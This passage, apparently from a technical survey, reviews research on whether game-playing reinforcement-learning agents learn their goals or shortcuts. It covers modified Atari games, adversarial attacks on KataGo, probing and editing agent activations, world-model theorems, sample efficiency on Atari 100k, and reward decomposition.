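HackAtari can change only what the console's memory exposes, which in practice often means switching something off. *JAXtari* removes this limit by rewriting the games from scratch to run on graphics processors. A researcher can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which never appear in the original game's memory, or alter gravity, enemy speeds and rewards in a few lines of code. Training is also much faster. A PPO agent that learns from pixels completes 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average on a single processor, so a researcher can test for a suspected shortcut and train a corrected agent in one working day.

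The paper repeats the experiment with PPO agents trained for 10 million steps on each of 15 games. It uses the same formula and again finds that performance fell under most of the changes, including simplifications, and rarely improved. In several games, an agent that learned from pixels failed when the pictures of objects were replaced, even though the gameplay stayed the same.

This confirms that the brittleness does not depend on the old console's quirks. It is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the 2025 study, because *JAXtari* has no human comparison and its list of changes is more mixed. The changes include a smaller paddle in Breakout and fog over the upper two thirds of the screen in Beam Rider, both of which would make the game harder even for a player who understood it completely. *JAXtari* warns that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best way to play, and recommends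 reporting the different types of change separately.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

All these tests depend on someone guessing which change might expose a weakness. In a two-player game, a researcher can automate the search for weaknesses by freezing the agent under test and training a second agent whose only reward is for beating it. The rules stay the same, so nobody can object that the test altered the game.

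Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo against an attacking program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than any human professional. Go is a contest for territory in which a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. While planning its moves, the attacking program could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

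Its first successful method tricked KataGo into ending the game early, at a point where the computer scoring rules gave the attacker the win but a human scorer would not have. Go players reasonably objected that this was hardly a defeat at Go.

In the second method, which involved no such trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses a huge group of stones, and with it the game. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It also worked against other strong Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

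The attacker is not a strong Go player in general, and a competent human would see the danger to the ring. This serves the same purpose as the human comparison in the Atari tests. KataGo's reward was not at fault either, since it was for winning, which is the goal of Go. Most likely, its network never learned a general rule for when a group is in danger. It probably learned something that works for the shapes found in ordinary games but fails for large rings, which hardly ever occur when KataGo plays itself. On this explanation, KataGo lacks a concept it needs to reach the goal, and the defeats do not show that it lacks the goal itself.

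*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against attacks that exploit KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. The first was KataGo's own, which added positions with these groups to its training and should have worked if the only problem was a shortage of them. The second alternated for several rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with new variations on the ring.

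This failure is more stubborn than the one in Pong, where a single change to the input removed the shortcut. Searching for the worst possible opponent also tests something different from the Atari tests. It shows that an exploitable weakness exists, but not how often it matters. KataGo remains almost unbeatable against opponents who don't know the trick.

### How the tests can mislead

Some simplifications remove the agent's main source of points. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, PPO fell from 13,525 points to 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts. Such agents had got most of their points by punching monkeys. In Seaquest without enemies, C51 fell from about 124,000 points to 0, apparently for the same reason, since agents in that game mostly learn to shoot. People scored over 12,000 in that version, presumably by rescuing divers. The reward seems to explain failures like these at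 least as well as a shortcut does.

Training new agents on the changed game helps to show whether the original agents failed because they had memorised the old one. In Donkey Kong without barrels, PPO agents from the original game scored 0, and so did the PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the version without barrels, while people scored 50,000. The new agents had no habits from the original game. They failed because they never came across a reward, which is a problem of exploration. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same comparison supports the claim that agents memorise. Agents from the original maze scored 456 in a new maze, while agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228.

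Other changes do not simplify the game. People's scores in Boxing fell from about 1 point to −13 when only one arm worked. The altered Bank Heist replaces banks with two police cars, which chase the player from the start. All five deep agents tested on it in the 2025 study scored 0, but people also did slightly worse, so it is hard to call this version easier.

In Ms. Pac-Man, people's performance fell by 37% when Blüml and colleagues changed the maze. The agents' performance fell by 67% to 98%, but they had started with much higher scores, and DQN and IMPALA still did about as well as the people in the new maze. The researchers suggest that the players may have been tired, since most had already begun to do worse before the maze changed, or that they may have learned a safe route that was no use in the new one. In the earlier HackAtari study, people's performance instead improved from 4,592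 to 6,149, but there were very few players and their scores varied widely.

If the second reason is right, people did what critics accuse the agents of doing, but to a lesser degree. Yet nobody would conclude that these players didn't understand that the aim is to eat the dots and avoid the ghosts. When a person's or an agent's score falls after the maze changes, it shows that some of their skill was tied to the old maze.

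An agent with a brittle visual system can also appear not to understand the game's goal. When the player's boxer turned red, PPO's score in Boxing dropped from 99 to −1. The agent that saw plain blocks used the same learning algorithm and scored 96 in both versions. The first agent probably could no longer pick out its own boxer, so it would play badly whatever it was trying to do. Colour changes are especially likely to cause this confusion because these agents usually see the game in shades of grey. A new colour that a person can easily tell apart may have a brightness that the agent associates with something else.

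Agents are sensitive to more than colour. *JAXtari* notes that they generally cannot move between two independently written versions of the same game, even though the rules and the goal are the same, because tiny differences in timing or randomness disrupt them. Almost any fall in score could therefore be due to general fragility. To tie the fall to a particular misunderstanding, a tester needs to show that the agent copes with other changes of a similar size, and that it fails as it would if it relied on the suspected shortcut. The Pong test in which the opponent freezes comes close to meeting this standard, because it interferes with one specific cue at one specific moment.

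Testing an agent on one changed version of its game is rarely enough. In Freeway with the cars stopped, M-DQN made almost no crossings, while IMPALA made 35. Blüml and colleagues also tried a version that, according to its label, stops the cars at the edge. In that version, M-DQN made 40 crossings and IMPALA made 11. Either test alone would have wrongly suggested that one of the agents understood how to cross a road.

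## Looking inside an agent for the goal

Changing a game shows how an agent plays, but different processes inside the agent could produce the same play. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between the screen and the action. Unlike the weights, activations change with every screen. Researchers can record all of them, overwrite some, and run the same situation again.

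### What would count as a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe two properties of goals. A goal steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will train, but will lengthen their runs gradually. If they learn that stretching helps prevent injury, they will start to stretch. Habits don't adjust in this way, so psychologists test whether a rat is acting on a goal or a habit by moving the water in a maze and seeing whether the rat stops running to the old place. The corridor agent fails this test because it walks to cell 1 even after the key has gone.

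The title refers to the distinction in linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho treat the rewards as form and the ordering of policies from better to worse as their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are best. Two sets of rewards can therefore have the same meaning. For example, adding potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

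Some preferences cannot take this form. Suppose an agent always passes through two rooms in turn and picks left or right in each. The designer wants the same choice in both rooms and doesn't mind which. If each reward depends only on the current room and choice, the returns for left-left and right-right have the same sum as those for left-right and right-left. The two good policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the two bad ones. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that rewards of this kind can't single out.

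Anyone who claims that an agent represents a goal must show that an observer can read the supposed goal from the agent's activations, that editing those activations changes what the agent pursues, and that they stand for an outcome, such as getting the ball past the opponent in Pong, rather than a cue that goes with it, such as the height of the opponent's paddle. Finding a number inside the agent that rises with the score would not be enough. A failed search proves little, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong thing. As Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), nothing guarantees that a subject represents a task as the experimenter does.

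### Reading the activations

Researchers usually read an agent's activations by probing, which means testing how well a simple classifier can predict some fact about the game from them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) probed agents from XLand, DeepMind's 3D world of computer-generated games. An XLand goal is a set of conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while being near a yellow one, or a choice between several such sets. The agent receives the goal and a first-person view as inputs. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the conditions hold, but the reward is never an input, so the agent has to work out from the picture whether it has succeeded.

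The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes and grouped similar activations into clusters without using any information about what was happening in the game. They then tested whether they could guess a yes-or-no fact from the cluster alone. They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates when the fact is true and when it is false. Pure guessing scores 0.5 even if the fact is rarely true. They counted a fact as present in the activations if balanced accuracy was 0.8 or above.

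Whether the agent was in a rewarding state and whether it still had to change one condition or several both passed this threshold. When a goal offered a choice, the state of the conditions for the options the agent was not pursuing did not pass in any part of the network that the researchers examined. They take this to mean that the agent tracks only what matters to the option it is pursuing, though a different probe might have found more.

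The agents could also switch goals. In 500 simple tasks, Stooke and colleagues replaced the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agents scored almost the same as agents whose memory the researchers had wiped at the switch. The Frostbite critique had found that DQN lacked this flexibility. But XLand's designers give the agent its goal, so the result doesn't show that an agent could work out a game's goal from its score.

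A successful probe also does not show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem in studying GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to move to a goal square in a grid of text characters. A small neural network could identify each cell's contents from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was 39.1% accurate on grids where the small network was 75.7% accurate. The decoded map also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the right goal but an inaccurate representation of the grid.

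Yet the model's choices did not change when the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions in the text where they had used probes to decode the map. The choices changed only when they edited all the layers at once, and only at certain other positions. The model may keep the same information in many places, or it may never use the copy that the probes found.

In another test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The corridor agent had learned nothing about what keys do, whereas this model seems to have already associated keys with progress, which did not apply in this grid.

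### Moving the cheese

Editing a network's activations tests whether they affect its behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent is more likely to go to cheese that is close on the screen, even if the path to it is long.

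The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations laid out like the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

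They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, but the control was only partial. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

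This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese. It is weaker evidence that the edited activations are a goal. The edits make the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, and they could do that without changing its goal. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but they report that the subtraction was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network.

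A similar edit for the corner made the agent more likely to head there while the cheese was still in the maze, which comes closer to changing what the agent pursues. Surprisingly, the opposite edit did not make it less likely to go there. The designer did not intend the corner to be the goal, so a goal that researchers can find and strengthen is not necessarily the one the agent was meant to learn. Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when a network tracks the intended goal, since this one tracks the cheese and the agent still sometimes walks away from it.

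### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete study of this kind and combines probing with editing. It examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had trained for 250 million steps across many levels. It had no explicit world model and no search procedure, but its network processed the board three times before each move.

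Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for either. For each square, a linear probe received only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It predicted both directions far better than a similar probe that received the board itself, so the agent, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation needed for the prediction.

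The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a short route that would fail with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate, as expected if it was using the time to search.

They then tried to change the plans. They used levels built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

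| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely from one vector to the next, but the gap is large in most rows. The researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step, but stopped adding the direction once the agent had started on the long route. The edits so kept marking the short route as unused, but the agent had to work out the rest of the long one itself. These plans are therefore readable, affect behaviour and concern future events on the board. The edits changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on targets, and nobody showed that the agent could be made to aim for anywhere else.

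Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes existing work on the inner mechanisms of agents as limited to toy environments and static settings.

### Agents with readable steps

A designer can avoid much of this investigation by building an agent from steps that people can read, as with the agent that exposed the Pong shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues call this design a successive concept bottleneck, because all information has to pass through concepts that people understand. The agent first receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects. A small network learns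 to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which plays the game.

A person can delete any object, property, relation or action before training. The researchers removed the Pong shortcut by deleting the opponent. In an ordinary network, it would be hard to know what to delete, and the maze study suggests there may be many copies of it.

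The concept agents were easier to read and still played at least as well as ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games after 20 million frames of training, and slightly better on five of them. However, people had helped them by removing concepts they thought unimportant and by adding rewards in some games. In Skiing, which gives its large reward for passing between flags only at the end of the game, agents without the added rewards did worse than random play.

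The designer also supplies the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues took the object lists from the console's memory, which is nearly free of errors. When they hid 5% of the objects and blurred the positions by a few pixels, a version of the agent that kept its neural network had noticeable trouble only in Kangaroo. But the lists don't include mazes, so the design does not yet suit Ms. Pac-Man.

A person can also read a policy without finding a goal in it. In one Skiing position, the tree outputs "right" because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. A person who knows the sport will recognise an attempt to steer between the flags, but the tree contains only thresholds and actions, as the corridor table contained only numbers.

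A readable policy can quickly show that an agent has not learned the goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree directly instead of converting a neural network into one, since conversion can lose information. In a small grid world with lava, inspecting the tree showed that the agent had not captured the task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree trained on random layouts solved them.

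### When an agent must have a model of its world

To pursue a goal flexibly, an agent needs some knowledge of what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have such knowledge if it is competent at enough multi-step goals. The term "world model" is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. In the theorem, the term means specifically an estimate of each probability P in the environment's transition rule.

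The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible, with fixed probabilities and some path from every state to every other. The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

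|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 51 determines the probability to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one, the same precision requires depth 101.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a jump succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent may aim either for more than k successes in ten jumps or for k or fewer. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it prefers "more than 6" to "6 or fewer", but "7 or fewer" to "more than 7", its choices imply that the jump succeeds about seven times in ten. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent with purely immediate goals can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal, because looking only one step ahead doesn't require knowing them.

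They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

An agent trained only on one game's score does not meet these conditions. DQN has no input for a goal, so nobody can offer it the choices that the proof needs. The corridor shows why one goal is not enough. If the floor were slippery and one move in five left the agent where it was, the best policy would still be to go left until it has the key and then go right. So nobody could tell from the policy whether the floor is slippery. The corridor also fails the condition that every state must be reachable from every other, because the agent can't put the key back.

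XLand agents take goals as inputs, but each goal is a condition to meet at one moment rather than a sequence, and the agents see only part of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, to agents that act partly at random, and to less general agents. Randomness in an agent's actions makes the recovered model less accurate.

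An agent that falls outside the theorem may still have a model. The Sokoban agent has only one goal, yet it appears to predict the results of its pushes, probably because the levels vary and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The theorem takes the goal as given and recovers the model, so it does not help to find a goal. Richens and colleagues add that it proves the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an agent that met every condition of the theorem could fail when a tester changes its game, because coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

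## Measuring how much play an agent needs

The other common complaint about game-playing agents is that they need far more play than people do. Learning can take a lot of play for two reasons, either of which can occur without the other. A game may have more situations than an agent could ever try, or its rewards may be so rare that random play hardly ever finds one.

### The number of situations

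A maze in Ms. Pac-Man has about 150 pellets, each either eaten or still there, so the pellets alone allow 2^150, or about 10^45, arrangements. If Ms. Pac-Man and the four ghosts could each stand in 200 places, the total number of arrangements would be about 5 × 10^56. Many of these can't occur, because the player eats pellets along a connected path, but an agent that trains for 50 million steps will still see only a tiny fraction of the rest.

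Theorists express this cost as a sample-complexity bound, a number of samples that is enough to learn good values. One sample is one try of one action in one state. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound is, up to a constant factor,

S A log(S A / δ) / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

S is the number of states and A the number of actions, so a table of values has S A entries. ε is the largest error allowed in those values, and halving it quadruples the number of samples. δ is the accepted chance of failure, and lowering it adds few samples because it appears inside a logarithm. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent has to look, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000.

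In the worst case, where outcomes are random and no state resembles any other, no method can manage with far fewer samples than the formula gives. For the corridor with the key, which has 16 entries, the formula gives about 9 million samples if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. But nothing in the corridor is random, so 16 samples, one for each entry, would be enough to learn everything about it. For Ms. Pac-Man, the formula gives more than 10^45 samples. An agent can play it reasonably after 100,000 steps only because the same move is right on many screens, regardless of which pellets are missing in the far corner.

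### Rare rewards

The bound assumes that the agent can try any action in any state at will. A real player has to reach the state first.

Suppose a game requires 12 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time. Any mistake sends the player back to the start, and the only reward comes at the end. The game has 12 states, so a table with a value for every move in every state has only 48 entries, but random play needs 4^12, or 16.8 million, attempts on average to succeed. Most attempts fail within a move or two, so the total is about 22 million moves, or 17 days of play at 15 moves a second. In 100,000 moves, random play has about a 1 in 220 chance of succeeding. Until it succeeds, an agent like DQN has no reward to learn from.

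Better exploration can avoid most of these attempts. An agent that never repeated a failed move would finish within 37 attempts, but it would have to recognise each position and treat a restart as a sign of a mistake. A reward partway along would also help a great deal.

The Deep Sea test has a similar structure, in which one wrong move makes the reward unreachable. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that DQN, PPO and their own DreamerV3 all scored 0 on it. Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, scored a perfect 1. Yet DreamerV3 had a higher average than Bootstrapped DQN across the full set of tests that includes Deep Sea, so an agent can learn efficiently in general and still explore badly.

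### Two hours on 26 games

The Atari 100k benchmark mostly leaves out the problem of rare rewards. Feigenbaum and colleagues say its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory, and Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are not among them. The limit of 100,000 steps, just under two hours of play, roughly matches the human tester's practice time. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) says agents without this limit usually train for 500 times as long.

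Two of the games are still hard to explore. In Freeway, the chicken scores only for a complete crossing, and random play scores 0. DreamerV3 also scored 0 in the tests by Hafner and colleagues. In Private Eye, the tester scored 69,571, but few agents get past 100.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 1.045 on this benchmark, just above the human reference. Much of its efficiency comes from training on the same experience repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of play. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF makes eight per step. A network that reuses its data this heavily tends to overfit to its early experience, so every 40,000 updates BBF resets its last layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values.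 It keeps its stored experience and relearns from it.

BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, ranks this as the most important of BBF's changes. But a larger network is not enough on its own, since performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether more capacity would improve BBF. They lowered the replay ratio to 2 to save computation, and at that setting BBF had an IQM of 0.84. An ensemble of five BBF networks, which averages their value estimates, reached 0.96 and beat plain BBF on 15 of the 26 games. Averaging helps because Q-learning builds its targets from the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. A single network enlarged to about the same total size as the ensemble reached 0.72. The ensemble took eight times as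 much computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) as plain BBF, and the enlarged network took 14 times as much.

More computation cannot replace play indefinitely. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the replay ratio from 1 to 8 on four games. Performance in Bank Heist kept improving, but in Breakout it was best at a low ratio and then fell. Their agent has an IQM of 1.07, slightly above BBF's, and beats the human tester on 14 of the 26 games, compared with 12 for BBF. An agent can therefore have an IQM above 1 and still lose to the tester on about half the games.

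### Agents that learn a model of the game

An agent can also learn from less play by building a world model and practising inside it. DreamerV3's model predicts a compressed version of the next screen, the reward, and whether the game continues. The agent improves its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, then chooses its real actions without search. The agent in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) also learns a model, but searches through imagined futures before each move. It also uses the model to re-evaluate old experience. The rewards recorded early in training came from a weaker policy, so the agent imagines how its current policy would continue from the same point.

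| Agent | Learned model | Search before each move | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 | not given |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | No | No | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| BBF, replay ratio 8 | No | No | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| EASimulus | Yes | No | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| DreamerV3, re-implemented | Yes | No | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The last two rows come from *From Observations to Events* by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026). Their agent, EASimulus, learns to predict both the screen and which parts of it will change. They call it the first model-based agent with an IQM above the human level, but they excluded agents that search, to keep the comparison fair. Schwarzer and colleagues credit the original EfficientZero with reaching that level earlier.

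Search is worth treating separately because it can improve play greatly but takes more computation and more complicated code. Hafner and colleagues report that the original EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), also used higher-resolution images, information about lost lives, and early restarts, none of which DreamerV3 used. Knowing when it has lost a life gives an agent an immediate sign of failure that the score may not provide.

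Scores can differ even when they are reported under the same agent's name. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Hafner and colleagues report −4 for DreamerV3, a loss to the computer opponent. The comparison table in *EfficientZero V2* lists 18, and the re-implementation by Peng and colleagues scored 17.1, both easy wins. Different versions of the agent may explain part of the gap. *MINT* (November 2026), a paper on a variant of Q-learning, warns that published Atari 100k reference scores are not matched comparisons, because they come from different runs and use different evaluation details.

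The summary figures in the EfficientZero V2 paper don't match the game-by-game scores printed above them, which give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23 rather than 2.43 and 1.29. Breakout and Demon Attack together contribute about 1.0 to the recalculated mean. The interquartile mean of the average scores in each game is about 1.3 for EfficientZero V2 and 1.1 for BBF. EfficientZero V2 is probably the most sample-efficient agent in the table, but differences in protocol could account for some of its lead.

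### What people bring to a game

These scores compare agents with a person who already knew what ladders, keys and enemies look like. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing its structure, reward or shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each main version, knowing only that they should finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys.

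| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
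| Plain-block objects are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had used the pictures to guess the goal as well as to see where to walk. Hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were.

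With all the visual cues removed, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version was.

This game was too large for an agent that earns extra reward for reaching situations it cannot predict, so Dubey and colleagues tested the agent on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the normal pictures and about 600 times as many with the uninformative ones.

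The remaining gap cannot be credited entirely to a better way of learning, because even in the hardest version people knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. No experiment here compares a person and an agent who start with the same knowledge. This matters a good deal for comparing learning methods, but hardly at all for deciding whether to train an agent or a person for a job, since the person already has the knowledge.

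The two-hour count also leaves out the play used to develop an agent, since designers train many versions on the same 26 games before they report a final run. Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether this had given BBF an unfair advantage by testing it on 29 other Atari games. They also used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. BBF and DQN both scored lower on the other games, and on each set BBF roughly matched a DQN agent that had trained on 500 times as much play.

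Playing other games does not automatically give an agent the knowledge that people have. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained one agent on all 26 games together. Sharing halved the number of parameters, but the agent's mean score was 1.10, compared with 1.14 for an earlier method that trains a separate model for each game.

Broad knowledge without practice has limits too. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models trained on images and text but not on the games. Agents trained on each game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games compared. Each test lasted only 30 seconds, which favours quick reactions over working out what a game is about.

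### When play is cheap

Sample efficiency matters most when each step is slow, expensive or dangerous, as with a robot or a medical treatment. Steps in a simulated game are often fast, cheap and safe. At the speed reported in *JAXtari*, an agent can play a thousand times the 100,000 steps allowed by Atari 100k in 32 minutes, whereas BBF takes about ten hours on half a high-end GPU to learn from 100,000 steps. A designer with a fast simulator may therefore get a good agent sooner from a less sample-efficient method.

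The most efficient method over two hours may also not be the best over a longer run. BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, had lost most of its advantage over an older agent by a million steps, while BBF kept improving. For long training, Lintunen and Machado suggest looking at an agent's average score over the whole run, which is higher if the agent learns early, as well as its score at the end. By that average, their agent Wayfarer performed at least about as well as DreamerV3 on their ten difficult games.

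Fast play doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. At *JAXtari*'s speed, random play would take about seven minutes to complete the 12-move game, but nearly eleven months if the game required 20 moves.

Sample efficiency is also no evidence that an agent has learned the goal, because researchers measure it by the score. In Kangaroo, BBF averaged 5,344 points in the runs by Feigenbaum and colleagues, well above the tester's 3,035. Punching monkeys also earns points, so the score does not show whether BBF learned to reach the joey. DreamerV3 averaged 9.86 out of 10 in CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of every level. An agent that had learned only to run right and avoid obstacles could score just as well.

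Learning from less play could make a shortcut more likely. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2,000 of 100,000 training levels. An agent that mastered the game within 100 levels would see only about two such levels.

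## Splitting the reward among several learners

Reward decomposition can reduce the number of situations an agent has to learn about. The designer writes the reward as a sum of parts, such as one part for each pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a separate learner estimates the value of each part. Each learner can then ignore anything that doesn't affect its own part, such as the other pellets.

The learners control a single character, so the agent has to combine their values to choose each action. How well this works depends largely on which later moves are assumed when calculating each learner's values.

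### Learners that evaluate the shared policy

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design in which each learner has its own reward and reports a value for every available action. A central arbitrator adds up these values and picks the action with the highest total. Adding values uses more information than counting votes, because a vote does not show how much a learner would lose if the arbitrator picked a different action.

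The learners use an algorithm called Sarsa. It resembles Q-learning, but its update uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q_k(s, a) ← Q_k(s, a) + α [ r_k + γ Q_k(s′, a′) − Q_k(s, a) ]

Here r_k is learner k's part of the reward, and a′ is the action the arbitrator chooses in the next state s′. Q-learning would replace the value of a′ with learner k's highest value for any action in s′, whether or not the arbitrator would pick that action.

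With Sarsa, all the learners evaluate the policy that the agent as a whole is following, so their values add up correctly. If a policy earns 30 points from pellets on average and loses 10 to ghosts, it earns 20 overall. The arbitrator therefore has the same totals as a single learner would, and Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy. If the learners use Q-learning instead, the agent's behaviour is suboptimal. Kropotov (2020), in *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom*, attributes this to an "illusion of control": each learner calculates its values as if it could choose all the future actions.

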